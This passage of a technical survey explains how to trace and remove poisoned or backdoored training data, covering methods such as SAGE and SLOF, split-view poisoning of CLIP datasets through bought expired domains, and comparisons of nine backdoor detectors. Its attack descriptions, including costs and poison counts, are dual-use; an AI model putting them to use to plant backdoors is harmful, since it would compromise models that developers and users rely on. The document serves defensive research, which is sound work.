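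The defender therefore doesn't have to guess the number of poisons beforehand, as spectral signatures require. But the loop runs until the error is gone, whatever caused it. If the error was an ordinary mistake, the loop will delete clean images until the classification changes. If the image came from a backdoor attack, correcting it doesn't prove that the trigger has stopped working on other images. Hammoudeh and Lowd suggest a limit on the number of removals, beyond which a person should investigate.

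GAS was tested on two image attacks, one speech attack and one text attack. It ranked the poisons almost perfectly for speech and text, and identified most of them in the image attacks. One image test had 150 backdoor poisons among about 10,000 images. The other had 50 poisons among 25,000 images, made with convex polytope, the forerunner of bullseye polytope. Deep k-NN, the neighbour check designed for convex polytope, removed up to 4.3% of the clean images on average, which would be over 1,000 images in a set with 50 poisons.

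GAS requires copies of the model saved during training. A team that kept only the final model would have to repeat the training run, and the repeat might not reproduce the failure. GAS also requires retraining for each round of removal and calculates gradients for every layer, while Poison Forensics uses only the last layer. For a large model, these requirements may be reason enough to choose Poison Forensics.

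A related procedure, FIT, can help when the operators suspect an attack but don't know which input was the target. It calculates influence scores for many inputs and looks for one with an unusually large number of highly influential training images. To save time on large models, the operators can score all the inputs with only the final model, then rescore the most suspicious tenth with all the saved copies.

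Both tracing methods may struggle when classes are very unequal in size. For datasets with many classes, Hammoudeh and Lowd recommend that FIT compare each training image only with others that share its label. A class with 50 images gives a poor estimate of normal variation, and if most of those images are poisons, the median reflects the poisons rather than the clean images. K-means tends to divide large, varied groups before it separates small ones, so a rare clean class could stay grouped with the poisons through several rounds of Poison Forensics. Flagged images from small classes are therefore worth checking before deletion.

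### A quicker search near the target

*PIFC-CLD* (Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much simpler way to trace poisons from the bullseye polytope attack. The method takes the training images with the label the model wrongly gave, keeps the k closest to the misclassified image in feature space, and splits them into two clusters. Because the attack surrounds the misclassified image with poisons, the cluster centred nearer that image should contain them. The paper reports 99% precision and a 95% true positive rate on CIFAR-10 with k set to 25.

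Several inconsistencies make these figures hard to rely on:

- The formula in the paper selects the nearer cluster, but the step-by-step algorithm selects the farther one.
- The stated poisoning rates of 10% and 20% would mean at least 5,000 poisons. A search limited to 25 neighbours can't find 95% of those, so the rate must refer to some smaller group.
- The poisoned model's accuracy was 36.7%, although a successful bullseye-polytope attack normally leaves accuracy almost unchanged.

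The method also always labels one of the two clusters as poisoned, even if poisoning didn't cause the error. Checking the target's neighbours is still a sensible first step because it takes little time, but it can only provide candidates to examine. Gradient-matching poisons may not be among the neighbours.

### Using two confirmed poisons to find the rest

A defender who has confirmed a few poisons can search for similar images without knowing what the attacker was targeting. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues' method, SAGE, works from only two verified poisons and 20 verified clean images, two from each class.

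A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them, so SAGE fits nothing to them. It takes its feature vectors from a ResNet-18 that Han and colleagues trained on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset. During that training, the network had to predict the class of some images from their similarity to others with known labels. SAGE then applies the same rule to a different question, whether an image is poisoned:

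ĝᵢ = Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ) gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ sᵢⱼ)

Here sᵢⱼ is the cosine similarity between suspect image i and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if image j is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The constant τ controls how strongly the most similar images dominate the vote. SAGE removes the suspect if ĝᵢ is at least 0.5.

Suppose the two verified poisons carry the label "dog", and so does the suspect. The similarities below are invented, and τ is 13.

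| Verified images | Number | Similarity to the suspect | Weight of each vote | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisons | 2 | 0.80 | 32,860 | 65,720 |
| Clean dogs | 2 | 0.70 | 8,955 | 17,910 |
| Clean images of other classes | 18 | 0.20 | 13.5 | 242 |

The poisons account for 65,720 of the total weight of 83,872, so the suspect image scores 0.78 and SAGE removes it. If the similarities to the poisons and to the clean dogs were swapped, the score would be 0.21 and SAGE would keep the image.

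Han and colleagues give two different learned values of τ for what appears to be the same network, 13.05 in one table and 3.53 in another. With τ at 3.5, the suspect in the example would score only 0.36, because the 18 dissimilar images would gain a large share of the vote. A defender who rebuilds the method should use the τ learned in their own training run and check the results on images they already know to be poisoned or clean.

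Training the network took about 30 minutes, and scanning 50,000 images took four. The defender can reuse the network on other datasets.

### Results against triggerless attacks

In each of the nine CIFAR-10 tests of triggerless attacks, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average. It removed 769 to 995 images in total, and the attack success rate after retraining was at most 5%. The following table compares it with deep k-NN and EPIC when the attacker could change pixel values by up to 16. EPIC groups images by their gradients during training and drops those isolated from the rest.

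| Attack | Measure | SAGE | Deep k-NN | EPIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Poisons among images removed | 497 of 769 | 85 of 273 | 454 of 9,190 |
| | ASR | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | Poisons among images removed | 496 of 832 | 176 of 363 | 481 of 9,237 |
| | ASR | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| Gradient matching | Poisons among images removed | 480 of 897 | 39 of 225 | 60 of 20,174 |
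| | ASR | 5% | 10% | 5% |

EPIC held gradient matching to the same attack success rate as SAGE did, but it removed only 60 of the 500 poisons. Deleting as many images at random would have removed about 200. The poisoned share of the remaining images therefore rose from 1% to about 1.5%, yet the attack succeeded in only one of 20 attempts. EPIC may have removed the few poisons that mattered most, but anyone who reused its output as a cleaned dataset would train on a higher proportion of poisons than before.

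Another explanation is that the models with and without a defence differed in some other way. In the gradient-matching test, accuracy was 94.9% without a defence and 90.1% with deep k-NN, which removed only 225 of 50,000 images. Removing so few images is very unlikely to lower accuracy by almost five percentage points. Accuracy fell to between 88% and 91% with every defence tested against this attack, so something else in the training probably changed, and that change may also have weakened the attack. The counts of poisons found are better evidence for SAGE because they don't depend on how the final model was trained.

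Deep k-NN removed the fewest images. It found between 4% and 44% of the poisons across the nine tests, and 46% to 91% of the images it removed were clean. The attack success rate never exceeded 20% afterwards. In the bullseye-polytope test in the table, accuracy barely changed, so the attack may have failed because about a third of the poisons were removed. The poisons in this attack have to surround their target, and they may stop working when too many are missing.

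Deep k-NN's results depend heavily on the test. Han and colleagues set k to 5,000, the number of images in a class. When Shan and colleagues adapted deep k-NN for tracing, it found 74% of the bullseye-polytope poisons on CIFAR-10 with 36% precision, and 54% of the gradient-matching poisons with 49% precision. The method needs no verified images, so it is useful before an investigation has produced any, but a defender shouldn't expect it to recover most of the poisons.

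### Where SAGE does less well

On Tiny ImageNet, Han and colleagues tested SAGE against the bullseye polytope attack with 250 poisons. SAGE found an average of 126 poisons and removed 61 clean images. The attack's successes fell from six in 20 attempts to two in 20, which could be chance. In the same test, Deep k-NN found 78 poisons, and EPIC found 87 but removed about 40,000 images.

Clean-label backdoors were harder to suppress. The next table covers Narcissus and the three versions of Wicked Oddities on CIFAR-10. Its last column gives the lowest attack success rate among the other defences that kept accuracy above 90%.

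| Attack | ASR with no defence | ASR with SAGE | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91.2% | 13.1% | 4.3%, activation clustering |
| Wicked Oddities, patch | 89.7% | 27.2% | 80.7%, confusion training |
| Wicked Oddities, waves | 93.7% | 34.0% | 76.1%, confusion training |
| Wicked Oddities, blended image | 93.8% | 46.2% | 56.1%, SPECTRE |

SAGE was by far the best of these methods against two of the three Wicked Oddities attacks, but the backdoor still worked 27% to 46% of the time. That is dangerous because an attacker can try again with another image. FLARE reduced the rate to between 7% and 10% on the same three attacks, but it left models with an accuracy of 46% to 55%, which is too low to be useful.

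SAGE can find only poisons that resemble the examples it has. An attacker could make the poisons more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack somewhat. Han and colleagues did not test this. They warn that a network trained on CIFAR-100 may work less well on medical scans or other unfamiliar images.

### Confirming the first two poisons

SAGE's small verified set includes two images that someone has proved to be poisons. Han and colleagues assume that these come from a forensic expert, an incident investigation or careful inspection of a sample. Inspecting a random sample is the least promising of these. If 1% of the dataset is poisoned, a perfect inspector has to examine 200 images on average to find two poisons. If the poisons are correctly labelled, the annotators in Zeng and colleagues' experiment would need to examine about 1,400 images to catch two. They would also reject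 about 130 clean images, and could not tell which two of the rejected images were the poisons.

A traced incident is a much better starting point. The lowest precision in the Poison Forensics tests was 98.4%. At that precision, if an attack really took place, two images picked at random from the list of suspects would both be poisons about 97% of the time.

The simplest check for a backdoor is to look for the same trigger in the misclassified image and the suspected images. This works for patches and eyeglasses, but not for faint or varied triggers.

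If the original of a suspect image exists, on the web page it came from or in a photographer's archive, the defender can subtract it from the suspect image. Resizing and compression also change pixels, so the defender should compare the difference with those for other images processed the same way. A pattern that appears only in the suspects, or that resembles the target image, is strong evidence of tampering.

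The defender can also retrain several times without the suspect images, and several times without an equal number of randomly chosen images from the same class. If the error disappears only in the first set of runs, the suspects probably include the poisons that caused it. This test applies only to the group as a whole, because removing a single poison usually changes nothing when the remaining poisons can sustain the attack.

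Records of who supplied each image, and when, can support these checks. Several suspect images from one new contributor are stronger evidence of poisoning than the same number spread across the dataset. But shared origin alone doesn't prove that an image is poisoned, since a dishonest supplier may send mostly clean images.

The verified clean images also need careful checking. With only two per class, one that is really a poison could protect many similar poisons from removal, though Han and colleagues did not measure this effect. If the tracing has produced a good list, confirming more than two poisons is also worthwhile. Two were enough in the CIFAR-10 tests when the clean examples covered every class evenly, but SAGE needed about five to find a similar number of poisons when Han and colleagues chose the clean examples at random.

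## Cleaning large collections of images and captions

Most of the detectors described so far compare images that share a label. Images collected from the web have captions instead, often taken from the page where the image appeared, and few captions occur often enough to form a group that a detector could cluster or average.

These collections train models such as CLIP, which learns to match pictures with text. CLIP has one network for images, f, and another for captions, g. For picture xᵢ and its caption cᵢ, training lowers

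−log [exp(f(xᵢ)·g(cᵢ)/T) / Σⱼ exp(f(xᵢ)·g(cⱼ)/T)]

where T is a constant and the sum covers every caption in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption against the pictures. The result is one feature space in which a photo of a dog lies near the words "a photo of a dog". A user can then classify a picture without further training by checking which class description is closest to it.

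An attacker needs pictures paired with captions that name the wrong thing. *Better Safe than Sorry* (2023) describes two sources for those captions: real captions in the dataset that mention the attacker's class, and the 80 stock descriptions that CLIP's developers wrote for classifying images. To plant a backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to random pictures and gives them these captions.

An attacker can manipulate a model by poisoning very few image-caption pairs. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021) tested this on Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a set of about three million web images with captions. Three poisoned pairs made the model misclassify a chosen picture as the attacker's class 40% of the time. According to the paper, a similar attack on semi-supervised learning, which trains on both labelled and unlabelled images, requires poisoning a share of the data a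 thousand times larger. Poisoning 0.01% of a dataset, or about 300 pairs in CC3M, was enough to create a backdoor.

### Buying a share of the dataset

Distributors of web collections often publish a list of links and captions instead of the pictures, because of storage costs, privacy and copyright. Anyone who wants the dataset has to download the pictures, which may have changed since the distributor made the list. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed how cheaply an attacker could exploit this. Some links point to expired domains, which anyone can buy and use to return different pictures at the old addresses. The researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the distributor and the later user see different content at the same link.

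Researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two locations, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale. In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 40,000 images, for $60 a year.

Attackers can more easily buy control of images in old datasets because more of the links have expired, but new datasets are also vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release $1,000 would already have been enough to buy control of 0.1% of its images.

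The attack only affects people who download the dataset after the attacker buys the domains. To count these downloads, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains for each dataset and recorded the requests. They returned an error message instead of an image, so they poisoned nothing. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Owning a domain doesn't let the attacker change the captions, which are in the published list, but the attacker can pick links whose captions already mention the desired class. To test this, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a CLIP model on it. The model gave the attacker's chosen picture the desired class in 60% of cases, though this is a rough estimate because it comes from only ten target classes. A similar attack made the safety filter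 of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, treat a harmless picture as unsafe more than 90% of the time.

They also searched for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures, which would suggest that someone had already done this. Among CC3M domains with more than ten images, they found one such domain when they compared pictures by appearance. It belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found no malicious domain in a sample of several thousand from LAION-400M. This search is a useful first step in cleaning a web collection because it doesn't require a suspect model and works no matter how well the attacker has hidden the trigger.

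### What distributors have done since

The obvious protection is a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if any part of the file does. If the distributor publishes the hash of each original image, the user can discard every download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted them, the distributors of six datasets, including CC3M and LAION-400M, published hashes of their images. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the most widely used download tool. But three large datasets released after the first version of the paper had no hashes.

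A dataset's hashes may not reveal that a picture has changed. An earlier LAION release had hashes computed from the text of each link and caption, which stay the same when the picture changes. LAION's revised five-billion-image collection does contain a hash of each image file, according to heise online's *RE-LAION-5B*. But LAION made the revision to remove known links to suspected child abuse material, and nothing in its announcement suggests that it also searched for poisoned images (LAION, 2024).

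The check also discards much of the data. Of the 3.3 million original CC3M images, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their hashes. Most of the other 1.8 million had presumably changed for innocent reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A user who required exact matches would keep only a third of the original dataset. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes, would keep more, but an attacker can design a poisoned image to pass them.

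A matching hash proves only that the picture is the one the distributor saw. If the picture was already poisoned when the distributor added its link, it will pass the check, so a developer still needs to inspect the images. The developer should also record exactly which files the model trained on. Two downloads from the same list can differ, so without this record the tracing methods described earlier may search the wrong files. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025), which introduces a tool for making such records, claims that most organisations can't say what data they used to train a model.

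### Looking for sparse neighbourhoods

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes a way to find poisoned images after training. The defender trains CLIP on the suspect collection, then examines where each image lies in feature space. The researchers found that the neighbourhoods of backdoor poisons are much sparser than those of clean images. Clean images of similar things gather in dense regions, but an image with a trigger has to match the attacker's captions whatever else it shows, which leaves it in a sparse region.

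The simplest measure of sparseness is d_k, the distance from an image to its k-th nearest neighbour. It was unreliable because this distance fell sharply for poisoned images as the poisoning rate rose but hardly changed for clean ones, so a cut-off that worked at one rate could fail at another. Clean images of rare subjects may also be far from their neighbours.

A better test is whether the picture's surroundings are sparse compared with those of its neighbours. The simplified local outlier factor, or SLOF, is

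SLOF(x) = (1/k) Σₒ d_k(x) / d_k(o)

where the sum covers the k nearest neighbours o of picture x. A score near 1 means that x and its neighbours lie in equally dense regions. The distances below are invented, with k set to 3.

| Picture | Its own d₃ | Its neighbours' d₃ | SLOF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, common subject | 0.20 | 0.19, 0.20, 0.21 | 1.0 |
| Clean, rare subject | 0.60 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 | 1.0 |
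| Poison | 0.60 | 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 | 2.5 |

Although the rare picture and the poison are equally far from their third neighbours, the ratio of that distance to the neighbours' own distances can separate them, because only the rare picture has neighbours as isolated as itself.

The study also uses a refinement called dimensionality-aware outlier detection (DAO). It raises each ratio to the power m, where m estimates how many directions the data vary in around that neighbour. It does this because the volume of a ball in m dimensions grows with its radius to the power m, so a distance 1.2 times as large means a density 1.44 times lower in two dimensions, but about 6.2 times lower in ten.

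Both scores can fail if the poisons are each other's nearest neighbours. A search through all of CC3M for a poison's 16 nearest neighbours might return 16 of the other 300 poisons, all in equally dense surroundings, and the score would be close to 1. Taking the neighbours from a random sample avoids this. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, a sample of 2,000 images contains 0.2 poisons on average, so nearly all the neighbours will be clean. Sampling would not work at the 5% or 10% poisoning rates common in tests on CIFAR-10, where the sample would contain 100 or 200 poisons.

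The density ratios detected the backdoor attacks easily, while existing detectors of backdoor samples failed. One of these was anti-backdoor learning, which flags images with unusually low losses early in training. It probably failed because CLIP's loss for an image depends on which other captions are in the batch, so it is a poor measure of how well the model has learned that image. Another was cognitive distillation, which finds the smallest part of an image that preserves the model's output and flags images for which that part is tiny. The comparison also included the detection step of SafeCLIP, the training-time defence from *Better Safe than Sorry*. SafeCLIP was made for CLIP, so at least one of the competing methods was not designed for labelled data.

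Scoring and cleaning CC3M took less than 15 minutes on four Nvidia A100 processors. That excludes training the suspect model, which takes far more computation. Carlini and colleagues used 16 A100s to train theirs on LAION-400M. If scoring time grows in proportion to the number of pictures, LAION-400M would take about 31 hours on the same four processors. The estimate is realistic only if the defender compares each picture with a sample of fixed size. Comparing every picture with every other would take more than five months.

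Even a fast method can raise millions of false alarms in a collection this large, too many to review by hand. Developers of web-scale models may discard the flagged pictures, since losing 1% of such a collection probably does little harm to the model. The three-picture attack on CC3M is a harder case, because the study is about backdoors, and good results against hundreds of pictures with a shared trigger are weak evidence that the scores would find three pictures that share no trigger.

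### A backdoor nobody is known to have planted

When the researchers ran their detector on the original CC3M, with no poisons added, it found a picture of a birthday cake that behaved like a poison. The picture appeared 798 times with the same caption, making up about 0.03% of the dataset, roughly three times the share an attacker needs for a backdoor. A public model from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models, had learned to associate the picture with the caption, so the picture worked as a trigger.

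No one is known to have put the cakes there for this purpose, so they are not poisoned samples by the definition used so far. But training on a distinctive pattern that always comes with the same words produces the same kind of rule whether the repetition was malicious or an accident of web design.

A detector that works from the model's behaviour can therefore find backdoors but can't show that anyone planted them deliberately. Evidence of that has to come from elsewhere, such as a domain that changed hands shortly before its pictures changed. Some researchers go further and argue that a planted backdoor may be indistinguishable from a natural feature of the data.

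Intent matters less to the person cleaning the dataset, because a backdoor that nobody planted is still dangerous. Anyone who discovers it can use it without having touched the training data. The developer should remove the repeated cake images but can keep one copy, since the harm comes from the repetition. Counting repeated captions takes little computing and would have flagged this one for review, but it would not catch an attacker who varies the captions.

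The discovery also complicates published experiments. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tested its defence for CLIP models on a copy of CC3M that it openly assumed to be clean, which was reasonable at the time. Suppose a researcher adds 300 poisons to CC3M, and a detector ranks all of them and all 798 cakes at the top of its list. If the researcher counts the cakes as clean, the detector's precision over those 1,098 pictures is 27%, although every one of them belongs to a working backdoor.

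### Pictures with several labelled objects

Object detection datasets also don't have a single label per image. Each image comes with a list of boxes, and each box has a class. An attacker can aim for a wrong class, a box in the wrong place, boxes around nothing or no box at all.

In *AutoDetect*, Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025) studied a patch attack called BadDet on 1,456 pictures of civilian and military vehicles. The attack was much less efficient than those on CLIP. With 20% of the images poisoned, its success rate never exceeded 10%. With 40%, it reached 52.2% in the best case, but the detector's F1 score on clean images, a measure that combines precision with the share of objects found, fell from 94.2% to 71.5%. In many cases, the detector misclassified clean images as the attacker's class as frequently as patched ones, so the wrong labels may have caused more of the errors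 than the patch did.

AutoDetect looks for the patch directly and needs no suspect model. Its autoencoder is trained on ordinary photographs, so it should reconstruct an unfamiliar patch badly. The method averages the reconstruction error over every 25-by-25-pixel square and scores the image by the highest average. It then compares this score with the scores of trusted images. For the vehicle pictures, 99 trusted images were enough.

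The AUROC was between 0.94 and 0.97 on three datasets when the patch was the same size as the square. For a patch of 10 by 10 pixels it was 0.503, no better than guessing, and shrinking the square to match raised it only to 0.632. Half the test images were poisoned. If the rate were 1%, catching 95% of the poisons while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean images would mean that only 16% of the flagged images were poisoned. Liezenga and colleagues did not retrain a model on the cleaned data, so it is unclear how much the missed poisons matter.

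### Images that train a generator

With image generators, a defender may have too few pictures to discard any. Textual inversion, for example, teaches an existing generator a new object or style by fitting a new "word" to a handful of examples. If all the examples are poisoned, removing them leaves nothing to train on.

*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025) proposes a defence, Safe-Zone Training, that keeps the pictures and tries to make the poison ineffective. It compresses the pictures as JPEGs, which weakens fine added noise. It then trains only on heavily noised versions of them, because the poisons do most of their damage at low noise levels. It also limits the loss to the part of the picture that shows the object.

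In one set of results, an attack lowered the trained generator's score from 0.30 to 0.26. JPEG compression alone restored it to 0.30, and the full defence raised it to 0.35. The defence also raised the score on clean pictures to 0.37, so part of the improvement came from better training in general. Like the training-time defences for classifiers, this defence protects only one training run.

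## Choosing a cut-off, removing images and checking the retrained model

A defender usually has to choose a detector without knowing which attack, if any, the dataset contains. The comparison in the SCR paper is a useful guide, with some reservations. Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors against twelve backdoor attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine attacks each on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. They counted a detector as failing if it found fewer than 80% of the poisoned images.

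### Nine detectors on the same attacks

The table gives each detector's average true positive rate, average false positive rate, and number of failures in all 30 tests. AGPD, a detector from 2025, uses the gradients of a network's activations to pick out suspicious classes and then suspicious images.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% / 2.0% | 99.9% / 0.4% | 99.8% / 0.2% | 0 |
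| Confusion training | 80.3% / 2.8% | 62.0% / 1.3% | 87.0% / 1.2% | 7 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% / 3.1% | 65.6% / 0.6% | 66.1% / 0.3% | 11 |
| AGPD | 71.2% / 4.1% | 43.3% / 0.2% | 63.9% / 15.8% | 12 |
| PSBD | 74.1% / 19.9% | 54.8% / 2.5% | 53.0% / 4.1% | 12 |
| SCAn | 40.0% / 0% | 65.9% / 0% | 65.7% / 0% | 13 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% / 5.0% | 68.8% / 5.1% | 77.8% / 5.0% | 14 |
| Beatrix | 81.2% / 3.9% | 37.4% / 3.7% | 53.7% / 10.6% | 16 |
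| FLARE | 41.3% / 10.3% | 52.7% / 1.1% | 33.3% / 0.3% | 17 |

Every detector except SCR failed at least once on each dataset. The averages don't show how abrupt these failures were. In six of its seven failures, confusion training found no poisons. The BPP attack, for example, makes a trigger by reducing the number of colours in a picture. Confusion training missed every BPP poison on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but found 99.1% of them on Tiny ImageNet. False positive rates were just as uneven for some methods. AGPD flagged no clean images in several tests and more than a third of them in others.

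Running two detectors with different assumptions reduces the risk. Confusion training found at least 80% of the poisons in 23 of the 30 tests and PSBD did in 18, but at least one of them did in 28. However, a defender who removes everything that either method flags would also remove more clean images, between 20% and 23% of them on average on CIFAR-10.

SPECTRE's published false positive rate against COMBAT, a clean-label attack, looks like a misprint. It is given as 32.90%, or about 15,600 clean images, but Yang and colleagues had told SPECTRE which class to examine, and that class held only 5,000 images. A rate of 3.29% would match the other tests, in which SPECTRE removed as many images as there were poisons. With that correction, its average false positive rate on CIFAR-10 falls from 3.1% to about 0.6%.

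### How far to trust the ranking

The developers of the winning method ran this comparison, and some of the losing methods did much better in their own developers' tests. These are detection rates on CIFAR-10:

| Detector and attack | Detector's own paper | SCR comparison | Known difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion training, Adap-Blend | 96.2% | 0% | 2,000 trusted images, then 300 |
| Confusion training, WaNet | 96.5% | 96.8% | 2,000 trusted images, then 300 |
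| FLARE, BadNets patch | 100% | 7.0% | Poisoning rate of 10%, then 1% |
| FLARE, WaNet | 98.1% | 1.4% | Poisoning rate of 10%, then 5% |
| FLARE, label-consistent | 100% | 100% | Poisoning rate of 10%, then 1% |

The differences in set-up don't explain all the gaps. When Qi and colleagues gave confusion training only 250 trusted images, it still found 92.7% of the Adap-Blend poisons, although it also flagged 21.4% of the clean images. Gao and colleagues, who were promoting a rival method, measured 93.5%. The zero in the SCR comparison therefore looks unrepresentative. In that test, confusion training flagged 5.6% of the clean images and no poisons, as it would if it had picked the wrong class as the attacker's target.

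FLARE's poor result on the patch attack is easier to explain than its result on WaNet, because Hou and colleagues did not test it at poisoning rates below 2%. SCAn also did worse than in an earlier third-party test, in which Qi and colleagues found that it caught at least 98% of the poisons from the BadNets, label-consistent and SIG attacks on CIFAR-10. In the SCR comparison, it failed to identify the poisoned class for any of the three attacks.

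SPECTRE was given the target class, so it didn't delete images from other classes. It was also given the number of poisons, which set how many images it removed, so every clean image it removed left a poison in the training set. Against WaNet on CIFAR-10, SPECTRE found 53.6% of the poisons and flagged 2.4% of the clean images. In Qi and colleagues' test, which had a more generous removal limit, it found 88.7% of the poisons and flagged 22.7% of the clean images. The cut-off may account for much of that difference.

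Other choices in the comparison favoured SCR. Each method that needed trusted images received 30 per class, the number at which SCR's detection rate levels off. All twelve attacks had a single target class, as SCR assumes, so the comparison did not test FLARE's ability to handle all-to-all attacks. None of the attacks was triggerless. SCR is still a sensible first choice against an ordinary backdoor because it had no failures in 30 tests, but the size of its advantage is uncertain until an independent team repeats the comparison.

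### Few poisons among many clean images

A patch attack on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons leaves 49,500 clean images, so each additional percentage point in the false positive rate means removing another 495 of them.

| Detector | Poisons flagged | Clean images flagged | Precision | Poisons left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 491 | 505 | 49% | 9 |
| Confusion training | 476 | 1,980 | 19% | 24 |
| SPECTRE, told the class and number | 474 | 25 | 95% | 26 |
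| PSBD | 500 | About 5,600 | 8% | 0 |
| AGPD | 354 | Almost none | Nearly 100% | 146 |

AGPD is the worst choice for cleaning despite having the best precision, because the 146 poisons it leaves would probably keep the backdoor working. In the earlier test of a filter based on SimCLR, the attack still succeeded 68.9% of the time with just 32 patch poisons left. Qi and colleagues' patch attack worked on every test image with about 150 poisons, judging from the removal rates they published for spectral signatures.

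PSBD has the worst precision but removes every poisoned image, and losing 11% of the clean images is tolerable on CIFAR-10. In Qi and colleagues' patch test with 250 trusted images, confusion training flagged 14.4% of the clean images. The retrained model's accuracy was 92.1%, compared with 93.8% for the undefended model, and the attack success rate was 1.0%. Accuracy in their tests stayed above 91% even when confusion training discarded more than a fifth of the dataset. PSBD is therefore a better choice than AGPD if the aim is a safe model and the dataset has images to spare.

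SCR is better than either for this attack. It removes about 1% of the clean images and leaves nine poisoned ones, which may be too few to sustain a patch backdoor.

AGPD's short list is more useful for tracing a dishonest supplier or for providing the verified examples that a method such as SAGE needs, because almost every image on it is a poison. Before using any list in this way, the defender has to confirm some of its entries, because on CIFAR-10 AGPD found none of the label-consistent poisons and flagged 15.7% of the clean images.

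The earlier formula for precision also gives a limit on the false positive rate. At least half of the flagged images are poisons only if

FPR ≤ p·TPR / (1 − p)

where p is the poisoning rate. With 500 poisons in 50,000 images and a true positive rate of 98.2%, the false positive rate has to be no more than about 0.99%. With 50 poisons, the limit is about 0.1%. As a rule of thumb, a detector needs a false positive rate below the poisoning rate to produce a list that is mostly poisons. Few detectors in the comparison did this reliably at a poisoning rate of 1%.

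### Where to put the cut-off

Most detectors give each image a score, and the defender has to choose a cut-off above which images are removed. This choice matters most when the dataset is clean, because every removal then discards a good image.

Spectral signatures and UltraClean rank the images and remove a fixed number or share, based on an assumed poisoning rate. Suppose a dataset has 500 poisons and the detector ranks them all at the top. A defender who expects 250 leaves half of them in, while one who expects 2,500 deletes 2,000 clean images. Missed poisons are usually more dangerous than lost clean images, so guessing high is safer.

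Even a correct guess of the number of poisons can fail if the ranking is poor. On Tiny ImageNet, the patch attack used 1,000 poisons, and Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE that number. It removed 508 poisons and about 495 clean images. If the attacker drew the poisons evenly from all 200 classes, the target class had only 495 clean images left, so SPECTRE removed nearly all of them. Poisons outnumbered clean images in that class two to one, and the clean images had become the outliers.

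A defender can place the cut-off in the largest gap between the scores in a class. If the scores are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3, 4.8 and 5.1, the cut-off goes between 1.3 and 4.8. The defender doesn't have to guess the number of poisons, but does need a rule for when to ignore the gap, because even a class with no poisons has a largest gap. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, describe a version for poisons that look unlike every class in the dataset. They sort the scores of each class into a histogram with 30 bars and look for a low point between two peaks. They treat the class as poisoned only if a large enough share of its images lies on the suspicious side of that point.

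Rules based on a gap can be very sensitive to their settings. Under an all-to-all patch attack, for example, FLARE flagged no clean images when its stability threshold was 0.03 or 0.04, but 40.7% of them when it was 0.05.

**Clean references.** The defender can score some trusted images and put the cut-off above nearly all of them. The simplest version uses the highest of m trusted scores. If the trusted images are typical, a new clean image is equally likely to take any of the m + 1 places in the combined ranking, so

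expected FPR = 1/(m + 1)

With 30 references, this gives a false positive rate of about 3.2%, and reaching 1% requires 99 references. SCR is designed to reach 1% with 30 by assuming the scores are normally distributed, but this fails if their tail is longer than a normal distribution's.

A cut-off set to flag a chosen share of clean images will flag roughly that share of an unpoisoned dataset, unless the method first decides which classes to examine. Qi and colleagues set STRIP to flag about 10% of clean images, and it flagged roughly that share of unpoisoned data. SCR, which screens the classes first, removed nothing from three unpoisoned datasets.

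Qi and colleagues also retrained models on unpoisoned datasets after removing the images each detector flagged. Models trained without any removal had an accuracy of 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and 97.0% on German traffic signs.

| Detector | Basis for removal | CIFAR-10 images removed | Accuracy | Traffic signs removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Assumed number of poisons | 15.0% | 91.3% | 39.1% | 94.8% |
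| SPECTRE | Assumed number of poisons | 7.5% | 92.0% | 3.1% | 95.9% |
| STRIP | Chosen share of clean images | 10.3% | 92.8% | 11.0% | 96.2% |
| Activation clustering | Two clusters in each class | 3.5% | 91.6% | 7.1% | 95.3% |
| SCAn | Test of each class | 2.4% | 92.8% | 2.1% | 96.5% |
| Confusion training | Test of each class, then the model's predictions | 2.2% | 92.2% | 3.3% | 96.3% |

The number of images removed is a poor guide to how much accuracy the retrained model loses. Activation clustering removed 3.5% of the CIFAR-10 training images, a third as many as STRIP, but lowered accuracy almost twice as much. A likely reason is that it removed images from only a few classes. If they all came from one class, that class would lose 1,750 of its 5,000 images.

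These false positive rates also vary between tests. Hou and colleagues found that confusion training flagged 7.9% of an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 18.7% of an unpoisoned Tiny ImageNet. FLARE flagged 0.01% and 2.9% in the same tests. A defender should measure the rate on their own data by running the detector on trusted images mixed into the dataset but not used as references. If it flags none of 300 such images, the true rate is probably below 1%.

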